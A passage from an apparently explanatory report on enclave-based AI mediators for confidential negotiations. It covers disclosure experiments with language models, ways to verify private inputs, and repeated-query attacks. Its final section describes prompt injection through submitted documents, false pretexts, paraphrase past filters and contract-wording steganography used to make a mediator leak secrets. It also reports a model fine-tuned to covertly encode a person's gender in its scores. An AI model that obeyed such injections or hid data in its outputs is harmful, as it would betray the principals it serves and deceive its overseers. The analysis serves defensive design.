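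Secrecy can also work against a cartel. Akbarpour and Li mention that auction houses may hide the winner's identity to encourage cartel members to cheat on one another. An enclave could prevent this cheating if it also controlled the keys needed to submit bids, because no member could then undercut the agreed price under its own name.

The cartel would still need its members to report their costs honestly. Each battery maker would want to win the contract at the inflated price, so it would have a reason to understate its costs. The program could discourage this by making the winner compensate the loser, but investigators could trace the payment.

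## Do people and language-model agents reveal more to a confidential mediator?

In the model of Stephenson and colleagues, a seller's agent in a sufficiently secure enclave does best by revealing the whole recipe. Real agents and the people who instruct them might hold some of it back. Researchers tested both agents and people in 2026, but none of the experiments used a working enclave.

### How language-model sellers respond to evidence of an enclave

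Bottazzi and Park had ten language models play the seller's agent. Each model read a summary of the NDAI proposal and then a message from a buyer's agent asking for the full technical details of an invention. It had to decide what to disclose, weighing progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. The researchers gave the models four kinds of evidence about their surroundings:

- a statement that there was no enclave and that messages might leak
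- a statement that there was an enclave, which would erase the messages if the talks failed
- the same statement about an enclave, plus a tool that the model had to call and that returned a valid attestation
- the same statement and tool, but with a failed attestation

With ten inventions and five repetitions of each combination, there were 2,000 runs. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared each reply with a list of the invention's secret details and scored the reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

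| Seller model | No enclave | Enclave, no check | Attestation passed | Attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
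| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| All ten models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

On average, simply telling the models there was an enclave raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passing attestation added only 0.023. A failed attestation had a much larger effect, making every model disclose less than when it was told there was no enclave.

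A passing attestation had a small average effect, but the direction of the effect varied by model. Seven models disclosed more than they had with the bare statement, and the other three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest increase, 0.403. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.531, and at least half of its replies after a passing attestation disclosed nothing.

Only GPT-5.2 came close to full disclosure, which is optimal under the theory. But it also disclosed more than half of the details when told that there was no enclave, so a seller who used it on an ordinary server could lose much of the recipe. Claude Opus 4.6 was cautious in every condition and revealed only a quarter of the details even in the best one, so a manufacturer's agent would have trouble pricing the recipe.

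None of these tests used a real enclave, and the attestation tool returned a prepared answer. This makes little difference to the models' behaviour, since they would have read the same text in a real enclave. Working without an enclave also made the experiment possible, because nobody outside a real NDAI session could read the replies to score them.

A more serious limitation is that the scores measure disclosure, which Bottazzi and Park treat as a sign of how secure the model considers its surroundings. A model could accept that the enclave was genuine and still withhold information, since the prompt mentioned that real enclaves are imperfect. A sensible seller might also release details in stages, but the judge scored only the first reply.

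The models that had a tool were also told to check the attestation before answering, and that instruction may itself have suggested danger. The cleanest comparison is therefore between a passing and a failing attestation, where the prompts were identical. All ten models disclosed more after a pass than after a failure, as they should, although three of them disclosed even more when the prompt didn't mention a check.

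The experiment grew out of a preliminary test with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The secrets were the players' planned moves. Bottazzi and Park expected confidential talks to produce more alliances between model players, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. The researchers suspected that the models had not taken the protection into account. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Another possible explanation is that erasing failed talks also erases promises that a player might later want to hold against an ally.

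Models can make good use of a mediator in simpler games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let agents hand over their moves to a mediator and found this to be one of the two most effective ways of sustaining cooperation. The mediator followed a public plan and held no confidential information.

### Why ordinary software should check the attestation

A language model runs the same computation on an ordinary server as in an enclave, so its only information about the hardware comes from the text it receives. Whoever controls that text can falsely state that there is an enclave. In the experiment, stating that there was an enclave, without offering any proof, raised average disclosure by 47%. A tool result that reads "attestation valid" is also text, and a dishonest host could forge it if it controlled the tool.

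The wording of agents' instructions alone can change disclosure even more than this. *Trilemma* (2026) tested seven open-weight models in an experiment where some agents had a private preference that they could mention to the others. With no confidentiality instruction, 71% of these agents revealed it. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strict one to 1%.

An ordinary program on the seller's own computer can run the check, and the result doesn't depend on what a prompt contains. The program can withhold the recipe if the check fails. If the check passes, the seller can tell its agent to answer technical questions fully, and the agent never has to judge whether its environment is safe.

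This determines whether the recipe enters the enclave but not what the agent does with it. In the experiment's closest condition, the models were told only that there was an enclave, and they disclosed less than half of the details on average. But those models had to decide for themselves how much to reveal, and the results of *Trilemma* suggest that a direct instruction would have a large effect. Bottazzi and Park propose studying the models' internal representations and training them to respond better to security evidence. That could reduce unnecessary reluctance, but a seller would still want the external check.

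### What the seller's agent should still hide

The seller's agent should treat the recipe and the seller's price limit differently. If the talks fail, the enclave stops the manufacturer from keeping either. But if the two companies use separate agents, the manufacturer's agent can exploit a revealed price limit during the session by offering barely more than the seller's minimum.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* paired language-model agents with a scripted opponent and added a sentence that disclosed private information to some of the negotiations. When both versions of a negotiation ended in a deal, the sentence reduced the surplus of the agent's principal by about 0.3 on a normalised scale. A guard on binding steps, written in ordinary code, removed nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't inspect messages and so didn't prevent disclosure.

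Some language models are worse than a script at exploiting what they learn. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents based on Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The agents' written reasoning showed that they had correctly identified the other side's priorities, but the seller tended to accommodate those priorities without asking for enough in return.

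Relying on this weakness would be unwise, because some newer models do use such information against the other side. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents traded two goods. When each agent knew only which good the other valued more, two GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7% of the possible joint gains. When they knew each other's exact values, this fell to 90.8%. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to gain by making the first worse off, exact information raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and cut the first's by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 agents, however, used exact information to find better trades, and their joint gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%.

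Agents can send their exact values to a neutral model instead of revealing them to an opponent. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 of the two-good markets. A third copy of the same model proposed a trade intended to maximise the total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. When the mediator had exact values, it came close to the maximum total gain. When it had less information, it did worse than the agents did by talking directly because, unlike them, it could not ask questions.

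The result supports using a neutral model for the parts of a deal that depend on each side's private valuations. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values, so the agents could not lie to it. The mediator also had a different goal from the negotiators, which may explain part of its success.

### People and post-settlement settlement

People often settle on a deal without noticing another that would be better for both sides. In 1985, the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed a remedy called post-settlement settlement. The parties first reach a deal in the usual way. A neutral third party then talks to each of them in confidence and suggests a replacement, which takes effect only if both accept it.

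Yang and Nyarko tested this procedure in an experiment on the sale of a web domain, with GPT-4.1 as the third party. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Each interview lasted three minutes. The model was given the deal and the chat but not the participants' confidential role instructions, so it could get that information only from the participants.

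Yang and Nyarko argue that disclosure is safer once the price is fixed. While the price is still open, a buyer with an urgent product launch will hide the deadline, since the seller could hold out for more. Afterwards, the buyer can mention it, and a seller who also wants to finish quickly can say so. If this doesn't lead to a better deal, both keep the one they had. The paper cites a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. When that location was also the cheapest for suppliers, 42% of them recommended it before the auction set the price, and 94% of the winners did so afterwards.

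A sceptic could reply that the replacement deal is just another negotiation, and Fey and Ramsay's result shows that adding a mediator doesn't by itself give people a reason to be honest. For example, a buyer who reveals an urgent deadline might receive a proposal that charges extra for a fast transfer. The buyer can refuse it and keep the first deal, but that right doesn't guarantee a fair share of the improvement.

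The argument also applies only to secrets that matter because they could affect the price. Once the two sides in the battery sale had agreed on a price, the seller could safely admit that it needs the money quickly, but the recipe would still be worth stealing until the manufacturer had paid.

The pairs adopted 65 of the 75 proposals. Participants offered this procedure rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group, a difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). They also considered the agreement fairer. The model added terms on matters such as payment dates and responsibility for the transfer. Only 16% of these pairs had included anything besides the price in their own deals.

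Earlier software had much less success with Raiffa's idea. In a study of a system called Inspire, 163 pairs reached deals that could be improved, but only 21 improved them afterwards. Yang and Nyarko point out that such systems relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and that pairs had to reopen their talks to improve the deal. GPT-4.1, by contrast, collected people's current preferences and drafted the new terms itself.

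The experiment used one invented scenario with a bonus of at most $3, and it measured satisfaction immediately afterwards. The control group had no interview, so some of the increase may come from the extra attention or from the promise of a "win-win" proposal. More importantly, the study can't establish that confidentiality made people reveal more, because no group spoke to a model that would pass on what it was told. Participants also had to trust the researchers' system, and their secrets were fictional. The study does provide good evidence that people will discuss their interests with a model and accept the terms it drafts, but it didn't test whether a company would give such a model a valuable recipe.

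### Other experiments with neutral models

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared private interviews by a GPT-4o system with interviews by professional mediators. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Trust rose by similar amounts after both kinds of interview, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the model and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. The model inferred the students' preferences with 36% less error than the professionals did, which suggests that a model can learn a lot from a ten-minute conversation.

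The system also affirmed what students said too often for a mediator, doing so in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the professionals' rate. Its students attached slightly more importance to the disputed issues afterward, while students who spoke to a professional attached less. Revised instructions brought the rate down to 16.8% in a second group of 22 students, but the rise in trust was then too small to be statistically significant. Both groups were small, and neither went on to negotiate.

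A mediator also has to use what it learns. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) examined this in 164 simulated disputes about an online purchase. A human seller argued with a GPT-4o buyer, with either a GPT-5 mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Both mediators could see each side's stated priorities. GPT-5 suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and sellers expressed less anger and other negative emotion after its messages. But 47% of the disputes with GPT-5 mediating still ended without agreement, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one, and these differences in agreement were not statistically significant.

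### Whether explaining the enclave helps

An enclave may not change what people are willing to share if they don't understand what it does. In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of enclaves on 966 people in the United States. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart-home device that would collect personal data and protect it with an enclave. The most helpful explanations avoided technical language and named a specific threat, such as malicious software elsewhere on the computer.

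Better explanations improved understanding but had little effect on willingness to use the technology. In the first survey, only 20 to 22% of participants were definitely willing, depending on the scenario, and 24 to 28% thought their data would be completely safe. Musale and colleagues had earlier found that people who understood enclaves were more comfortable sharing data. McCall and colleagues think the results differ partly because the earlier study asked about specific conditions for sharing, while theirs asked about willingness and safety in general. They also note that an enclave can't address every privacy concern.

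The participants also answered 86.5% of the questions about an enclave's capabilities correctly, but only 71.5% of those about its limitations. A principal with the same gap in understanding might trust a mediator too much once persuaded to use one. The surveys date from 2024 and concern consumers, whereas a battery company could ask its own engineers. Every participant also read that an enclave would protect the data, so the surveys measure the effect of explaining an enclave, not of having one.

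## How can the mediator tell whether a private input is true?

The battery seller could forge a laboratory report claiming a life of 3,000 charging cycles and submit it to the mediator. The enclave would keep the forgery secret, run the agreed model on it and sign the result, just as it would for a genuine report. The model might detect a clumsy fake, but both companies know in advance which model will be used, so the seller could test forgeries on its own copy until one passed.

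### Provenance, integrity and truth

The manufacturer needs to know who produced the report (its provenance), whether anyone has altered it since (its integrity), and whether the battery lasts 3,000 cycles. Digital signatures can establish provenance and integrity, but not truth. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a web standard for signed digital certificates, warns that a certificate can pass verification and still contain false claims.

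According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, Mid-Link Technology Testing, a Chinese laboratory, had in several instances copied another study's results or created false or otherwise invalid data. A signature on those reports would still have been valid, because they came from the laboratory and nobody had changed them afterwards. The agency now rejects all study data from Mid-Link until the laboratory deals with the problem. A mediator would need a similar list of laboratories to refuse, and the two companies would have to agree on it.

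### Documents signed by a laboratory

The simplest protection is to accept only signed reports. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (2026) describes an issuer, such as a university that awards degrees, a holder who keeps the certificate, and a verifier, such as an employer, who checks it. UN/CEFACT's *Conformity Credential*, a draft format from the United Nations body for trade facilitation, applies this to product testing and includes a sample battery certificate. In the battery sale, it would work as follows:

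1. The laboratory tests the cell and signs a credential that names the product, the standard it applied and the values it measured.
2. The seller keeps the credential and later sends it to the enclave.
3. The program in the enclave checks the signature against the laboratory's public key. If the seller has changed a single digit, the check fails.
4. The program checks that the laboratory has not revoked the credential and that an accreditation body recognises the laboratory. The credential may mention an accreditation, but this is only a claim until the accreditation body confirms it.

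The host controls the enclave's network connection, so it could supply an old revocation list. The program should therefore reject any list that is not recent.

The format also has a field that records whether the laboratory confirmed the product's identity. This matters because laboratories often test whatever the customer sends them. In 2026, VTT, a Finnish research centre, tested a cell for Donut Lab, which says it has developed a solid-state battery. Electronic Design's *VTT Report on Donut Lab’s Solid-State Battery is a Nothingburger* points out that the company supplied the cell and that an ordinary lithium-ion cell could have produced the same results. Even accurate measurements therefore could not show what was inside the cell.

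Attested sensors have the same limitation. A charging machine could contain a chip that signs each voltage and current reading with its own key, so neither the seller nor a dishonest technician could edit the results. But the signature shows only which machine took the reading. Someone still has to make sure the right cell stays connected to the machine, at the stated temperature, for the whole test.

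### Proving what a website showed

Many laboratories and registries don't sign their records but do show them to customers who log in to a website. A seller could easily fake a screenshot of such a record, and could also fake a recording of the encrypted connection. Zhang, Maram and colleagues explain in *DECO* (2019) that the web protocol TLS gives the website and the visitor the same secret key for authenticating messages, so the seller could write any page and make it look as if the laboratory's server had sent it. Proving what the server sent requires a witness to take part while the connection is open, according to *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), a post from TLSNotary, an open-source project that builds such proofs.

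In Town Crier, an early system of this kind, the witness is an enclave that logs in to the website, fetches the page and signs what it received. A mediator that already runs in an enclave could do the same, but the seller would have to give it the login details for the laboratory's website. Zhang and colleagues note that using several enclaves makes a false result less likely but doesn't protect the login details, because an attacker needs to break only one enclave that has them.

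DECO does without special hardware by dividing the key:

1. The seller and a verifier connect to the website together. Each holds only a share of the authentication key, while the website sees an ordinary visitor.
2. They jointly compute the encrypted request, so the verifier doesn't learn the seller's password.
3. When the reply arrives, the seller commits to it. Only then does the verifier hand over its share of the key, which is too late for the seller to forge a different reply.
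4. The seller reveals part of the page, or proves a statement about it, such as "the cycle life is above 3,000".

In tests over a wide-area network, the connection took 2.85 seconds and the request took 2.52 seconds. Producing the final proof took another 3 to 13 seconds.

Such a proof convinces only the party that acted as verifier. Anyone else has to consider that the verifier may have helped the seller invent the whole session. The manufacturer could avoid this problem by acting as the verifier. The seller could then reveal the page only inside the mediator's enclave, where the program would compare it with the commitment. If the manufacturer can't be online at the time, a notary can act as verifier instead and sign a statement for later use.

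| Witness to the connection | Whom the manufacturer must trust, besides the website |
|---|---|
| An enclave that fetches the page | The enclave's hardware and program |
| The manufacturer itself | Nobody |
| One notary | The notary, not to collude with the seller |
| Several notaries, of whom a set number must agree | Enough of them to prevent a false majority |

TLSNotary also offers a faster method, in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the seller and the website. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* warns that an attacker could deceive the verifier by diverting its connection to a server impersonating the website. According to the roadmap in PSE's *TLSNotary*, the software is still being developed towards version 1.0, and work on TLS 1.3, the newer version of the protocol, is paused.

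All these methods assume that the website's contents are accurate. If the seller can upload its own figures to the laboratory's website, even a perfect proof will show only that the website displayed them. The seller can also quote selectively. The number 3,000 might appear on the page as a design target, or as the result for someone else's cell. Zhang and colleagues address this by having the seller prove where the quoted text sits in the page's structure, for example in the field for measured cycle life, though the verifier still has to know what that field means.

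### Letting a model judge authenticated records

Evidence about a battery is often spread across test logs, invoices and emails that no fixed program can easily compare. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (2024) proposed passing authenticated private records directly to a model through a protected pipeline. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, built a version for issuing credentials. An enclave logs in to approved websites, fetches the records and gives them to a language model with a fixed prompt. The enclave then signs the model's answer, the prompt and a list of the sources. In one example, the model reads bank transactions and payroll emails and reports whether a person's income has been stable for a year.

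In the battery example, the model could read the laboratory's records and the seller's invoices and report whether several batches of cells had passed 3,000 cycles. The manufacturer would know that the records came from the listed sources and that the agreed model produced the answer. Breckenridge and colleagues say that this doesn't show that the answer is true.

Researchers tested how far someone could distort an answer using only genuine records. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, used people's Amazon purchases to rate their knowledge of electronics from 0 to 10. Three leading models supplied reference ratings, because no objectively correct score exists. The simulated attacker couldn't alter old purchases but could add new ones.

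| Spent on misleading purchases | Average distance from the nearest reference rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 points |
| $20 | 1.24 points |
| $100 | 1.75 points |

Requiring genuine records helps, because an attacker who could insert any text could move the score as far as it liked at no cost. But $20 was only about 5% of these people's average spending, and the attack was a simple one that others could improve on. A larger model might resist it better.

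A battery seller has far more money at stake. It could order many inexpensive tests under gentle conditions, and each would produce a genuine, favourable report. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest accepting only records older than a certain date, which would force an attacker to plan ahead. The companies could choose a cutoff date that falls before their first contact.

The choice of model creates a risk for the seller too. Breckenridge and colleagues fine-tuned a model to secretly encode the buyer's gender in the last digit of its score. When the score had to stay within 5 points out of 100 of the honest one, an observer could recover the gender 55 to 65% of the time, barely better than guessing. Without that limit, the observer could recover it 97 to 100% of the time. The seller should therefore be wary of a model that the manufacturer has fine-tuned, especially if the model can write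 free text.

### Testing the secret inside the enclave

When the secret is a model, a dataset or a piece of code, the mediator can test it directly and rely less on documents. Suppose the seller offers a model that predicts battery life, and the manufacturer has private measurements of how long its cells lasted. The enclave can run the model on each cell's early data, compare the predictions with the measured lifetimes and release only the accuracy. Neither party sees the other's input.

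In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a platform for this kind of private testing, to stop benchmark questions from leaking into language models' training data and making later scores meaningless. They ran Llama2-7B on a test set of 5,153 samples on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Each sample took 0.0535 seconds in confidential mode, 0.0530 seconds without it, and 12.3 seconds with secure multi-party computation. At those speeds, the full test takes under five minutes in confidential mode and about 18 hours with secure multi-party computation, which also requires the two machines to exchange about 199 terabytes.

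The test is only as good as its data, and here the manufacturer has a reason to cheat. It could include faulty measurements to make the seller's model look poor and bring down the price. Rajore and colleagues describe an audit that would make this harder:

1. The manufacturer publishes a cryptographic commitment to each measurement.
2. An auditor picks 100 of them at random, and the manufacturer opens those commitments.
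3. The auditor checks the 100 measurements. If fewer than 95% of the whole set were sound, the chance that all 100 would pass is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.
4. The enclave checks that the data used in the test match the same commitments, so the manufacturer can't show the auditor one dataset and use another.

The auditor sees 100 measurements, which the manufacturer may not want to show. The method also assumes that the auditor can judge each measurement separately. It would miss a set in which every measurement was accurate but all the cells had been kept unusually cold.

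When the private input is code, the πCreds prototype has a model read the secret source inside an enclave and sign its findings together with the code's hash. A customer relies on the findings only if the running service attests to the same hash. In a demonstration on a small web server, the model found a password-like key written into the code and a flaw that would let an attacker tamper with the database. It might miss a subtler flaw, particularly one the programmer had tried to hide.

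An enclave can check whether a battery recipe is consistent with known chemistry or run a simulation, but someone has to mix the materials and charge the cell thousands of times to confirm that the recipe works. A laboratory can test a finished cell without seeing the recipe, but this doesn't prove that the seller used the submitted recipe to make it. If the laboratory makes the cell itself, it knows which recipe was used, but the seller has to trust it to keep the recipe secret.

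### What the seller leaves out

A seller can also mislead the mediator with reports that are all genuine and accurate by withholding the one about the corroded machines. Signatures don't prevent this because, as UN/CEFACT's *Verifiable Credentials* states, they don't show whether the verifier has seen everything an issuer published. In an announcement of the W3C standard, van der Hiel notes that holders can present a subset of a credential, so a seller can also withhold part of a single certificate. This protects the names of the seller's suppliers, but it could also hide an unfavourable result.

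In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers may not gain by hiding test results. If the manufacturer knows that the seller has a result, the same unravelling can occur that pushes companies into accepting inspection. Sellers with good results show them, so the manufacturer expects worse from those who stay silent. The better sellers among those then show their results too, until only those with the worst result stay silent.

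The argument fails if the manufacturer isn't sure the seller has the evidence. Suppose recipes are equally likely to be worth anything from zero to €10 million, and a corrosion test would reveal the exact value. Sellers who never ran the test can't prove they didn't, so the manufacturer has to offer every silent seller the same price, including those hiding a bad result.

| Share of sellers who have run the test | Sellers who hide their result |
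|---|---|
| All | None, except those with worthless recipes |
| 80% | Those with recipes worth less than €3.1 million |
| 50% | Those with recipes worth less than €4.1 million |

The argument also requires the manufacturer to know that corrosion is a possible problem, and it weakens if a seller has reasons to withhold even a good result. An enclave can remove one such reason, the fear that a rival will learn from the result, so silence is more suspicious than it would be in an ordinary negotiation.

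The Donut Lab tests illustrate the difference. Electrek's *Donut Lab solid-state battery* (2026) reported in March that the company had published five test reports from VTT, none of which covered its two most important claims: an energy density of 400 watt-hours per kilogram and a life of 100,000 cycles. Energy density is easy to check by weighing a cell and measuring its output (CleanTechnica, 2026), so silence about it was informative, though the company might have been waiting for a better cell. A later test measured 409 watt-hours per kilogram, but according to Electrek, it used a different version of the cell and discharged it ten times more slowly. Silence about cycle life is less informative. Even at ten minutes per cycle, 100,000 cycles would take almost two years, so the company may not have had a result to hide.

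A mediator can make it harder for a seller to omit test results by obtaining a list of the tests that exist. UN/CEFACT mentions append-only logs as an optional way to check that published records are complete. If every accredited laboratory logged a hash of each report it issued to the seller, the mediator could ask for all the reports. The log would not include the seller's own experiments, so the manufacturer's agent can ask direct questions about those, such as whether anyone has seen the additive corrode equipment, and require signed answers. A seller who wants to hide corrosion must then refuse to answer or make a false statement that could later cost it money.

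### Deposits, warranties and payment by results

Some claims can be checked only after the sale. At four cycles a day, a cell needs about two years to complete 3,000 cycles. The seller could leave a deposit that it loses if the manufacturer later proves that it lied. Let G be the amount that a lie adds to the price, q the chance that the manufacturer can prove it, and D the deposit. If a seller who is caught has to return G and also loses D, lying doesn't pay when:

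q × D > (1 − q) × G

If the lie adds €2 million and the manufacturer has an even chance of proving it, the deposit must exceed €2 million to deter it. If the chance is only one in five, the deposit must exceed €8 million, more than the recipe's €6 million price. A small company couldn't afford this, and an honest one might fear losing the money through a mistaken ruling, so better evidence helps more than a larger deposit.

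Grossman's 1981 paper also dealt with warranties. Under a warranty, the seller pays if the battery fails, whether or not the seller lied. A warranty costs little for a seller who knows that its recipe is good, because it expects to pay rarely, so the manufacturer has reason to doubt a seller who refuses to offer one. However, a start-up might be bankrupt by the time the batteries fail.

Payment by results avoids that problem by holding back part of the price. The manufacturer could pay €4 million at once and place €2 million in escrow. An independent evaluator would measure the cells' performance, and Liu and Green's payment system could use the measurements to divide the escrowed money. If the cells lasted 2,400 cycles instead of 3,000, the seller would receive 80% of the escrowed money, or another €1.6 million.

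The evaluator has to be independent because the manufacturer would now gain by reporting a short life. An enclave would process false measurements just as it would have processed the seller's forged report. The manufacturer might also run its factory badly and blame the recipe. The companies could reduce such disputes by agreeing in advance how the test cells will be made and who will test them.

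### Proving fraud after the session is gone

Suppose the manufacturer discovers after two years that the cycle-life report was forged. The enclave erased the session long ago. The manufacturer still has the recipe and a signed hash of each file the seller submitted, but a hash can only confirm that a copy matches the original, and the seller may say that it has lost its copy. The contract could deal with this by treating a seller who can't produce a matching file as having lied.

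Another option is to keep an encrypted copy. UN/CEFACT's certificate format allows a laboratory to attach a hash of its evidence and store the evidence in encrypted form, with the key available on request. In the battery sale, the manufacturer and an arbitrator could each hold half of the key, so that neither could read the file alone and the seller couldn't block an investigation. But each stored copy adds to the risk of theft.

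The companies can keep a smaller record by separating the seller's factual claims from the rest of the session. When the agents reach a deal, the program could give the manufacturer the recipe and a short signed list of the claimed cycle life, the tests performed, and the seller's answer about corrosion. If a corrosion report with an earlier date was later found, the manufacturer could prove that the answer was false without needing a transcript. The enclave could still delete the price limits and the bargaining. After a failed session, it could delete everything, since the manufacturer would have paid nothing for the recipe.

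Signed evidence can also become unusable over time. A laboratory may close or take down the web page that lists its public keys. UN/CEFACT therefore advises issuers to keep the keys and revocation lists available for as long as anyone may need to check a certificate. The manufacturer should store its own copies of both at the time of the sale and keep the certificate file unchanged, because even re-saving the data in a different layout can invalidate the signature.

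## Can one party manipulate the mediator into revealing the other's secrets?

A mediator can reveal a secret even when its hardware works perfectly. An enclave stops outsiders from reading its memory, but the mediator has to send out an answer, and each party controls part of the text behind that answer. If the seller's documents cause the model to state the manufacturer's price limit, the enclave will encrypt, sign and deliver that answer like any other. Duddu and He ran three small language models in an enclave without further protection. Two of them revealed protected details in response to every hostile question about a private document, and the third did so more than half the time.

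### How a secret gets into a permitted answer

The best-known method is prompt injection, in which one party supplies text as data and the model follows it as an instruction. The model receives the agreed prompt, the recipe and the production data as one sequence of words, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. The seller could add an instruction to its laboratory notes for the mediator to mention the manufacturer's budget when explaining the price. The seller could also instruct the mediator to set the price at the top of that budget, so that the price would reveal the budget.

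A party can also use a false pretext. The manufacturer's agent could tell the seller's agent that the manufacturer can't make an offer until its finance department has recorded the seller's minimum price. This request sounds legitimate and contains no hidden instruction.

A model that refuses to state a secret may still paraphrase it. If a recipe's secret ingredient is manganese, an answer that mentions "element 25" reveals as much as the name does, but a filter that searches for the word "manganese" will miss it.

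The wording of an agreement can carry a secret too. A contract can use "shall" or "must", and put the delivery clause before or after the payment clause. Each choice between two equivalent versions can encode one bit, so twenty such choices can distinguish more than a million values. Anyone who doesn't know the code sees an ordinary contract. This works only if the model follows an injected instruction to encode the secret or someone trained it to do so.

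A careful model might resist all of this. But repeated sessions can reveal a secret even if every answer is honest and correct.

### What ten honest answers reveal

Suppose the program compares the manufacturer's bid with the seller's reserve price, the lowest it will accept, and returns only "yes" or "no". The reserve is one of 1,024 possible prices, in steps of €10,000 up to €10.24 million. It is actually €4 million. The manufacturer bids in the middle of the remaining range each time:

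| Session | Bid | Does it meet the reserve? | Prices still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €5.12 million | Yes | 512 |
| 2 | €2.56 million | No | 256 |
| 3 | €3.84 million | No | 128 |
| 4 | €4.48 million | Yes | 64 |
| 5 | €4.16 million | Yes | 32 |
| 6 | €4.00 million | Yes | 16 |
| 7 | €3.92 million | No | 8 |
| 8 | €3.96 million | No | 4 |
| 9 | €3.98 million | No | 2 |
| 10 | €3.99 million | No | 1 |

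Each answer halves the number of possible prices, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so ten sessions are always enough.

Binding bids make this search expensive. If a "yes" commits the manufacturer to buy, it pays €5.12 million on its first bid, €1.12 million more than the seller would have accepted. To avoid overpaying, it would have to start low and work upwards, and finding the exact reserve in steps of €10,000 would take 400 sessions. A rival that only wants information can't risk a "yes". But a real buyer can use repeated sessions to push down the price. If it raises its bid by €1.5 million each time, it buys the recipe in the third session for €4.5 million.

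A limit on the number of sessions protects the seller against this too. After three sessions of the original search, 128 prices are still possible, a range of €1.28 million. The seller's own software should count the sessions, because the program in the enclave may have no record of those held elsewhere. It should count them per secret and not per buyer, since the manufacturer could open more sessions through a subsidiary. The drawback of a limit is that an honest buyer who starts with a few low bids may run out of attempts.

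The program could also add noise to its answers. Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed in 2006 for publishing statistics about people, measures how much protection this gives. A program M has ε-differential privacy here if, for any two possible reserves r and r′ and any answer a:

P[M(r) = a] ≤ e^ε × P[M(r′) = a]

When ε is small, each answer is almost equally likely whatever the reserve is, so it reveals little about the reserve. Suppose the program answers correctly three times in four and wrongly otherwise. A "yes" is then at most three times as likely under one reserve as under another, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. ε adds up over repeated sessions. After ten, it can reach about 11, and the observed answers can be 59,049 times as likely under one reserve as under another.

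Noise slows the search but doesn't stop it. Each noisy answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so finding the reserve reliably takes at least about 53 sessions instead of ten. Systems that use differential privacy therefore usually also set a limit, called a privacy budget, on the total ε.

Wrong answers are hard to accept in a real sale, because the program would sometimes sell the recipe for less than the seller's minimum. Randomly refusing some good bids avoids this, but a "yes" would then prove that the bid met the reserve, and no value of ε would satisfy the definition. More practically, the seller can add a random margin to its reserve, say between zero and €1 million, and use the resulting figure in every session. Repeated bids would then reveal only that figure. If the seller drew a new margin each time, the lowest accepted bid would gradually approach the true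 reserve. Even with a fixed margin, the seller would lose the sale if the most the manufacturer would pay fell between the true reserve and the higher figure.

### How often agents give secrets away

SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark with a scripted opponent, also tests prompt injection and false pretexts. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models in 205 situations, such as refund disputes and private sales, and repeated each situation with seven opponent tactics. Four of the tactics changed only the opponent's wording, so any difference in those cases came from the wording.

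In one injection, the opponent's message contained a fake automated notice saying that AI agents had to confirm the customer's passport number and home address. Depending on the model, agents followed injected instructions in 5 to 57% of the episodes that contained them. When the opponent used a pretext to ask for a fact or price limit, agents revealed it in 2 to 56% of episodes. The share of episodes with a breach of duty was 16 percentage points higher with injection than with a cooperative opponent, and 4 points higher with pretexts. False deadlines and invented legal limits made no clear difference.

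A low rate doesn't always mean good judgement. The model that answered only 2% of pretexts was also the smallest, and represented its principal properly in 7% of episodes. The best model overall did so in 75% but followed a quarter of the injections. Liu turned off extended reasoning where possible and tested no leading commercial models, so a current mediator's rates may be lower.

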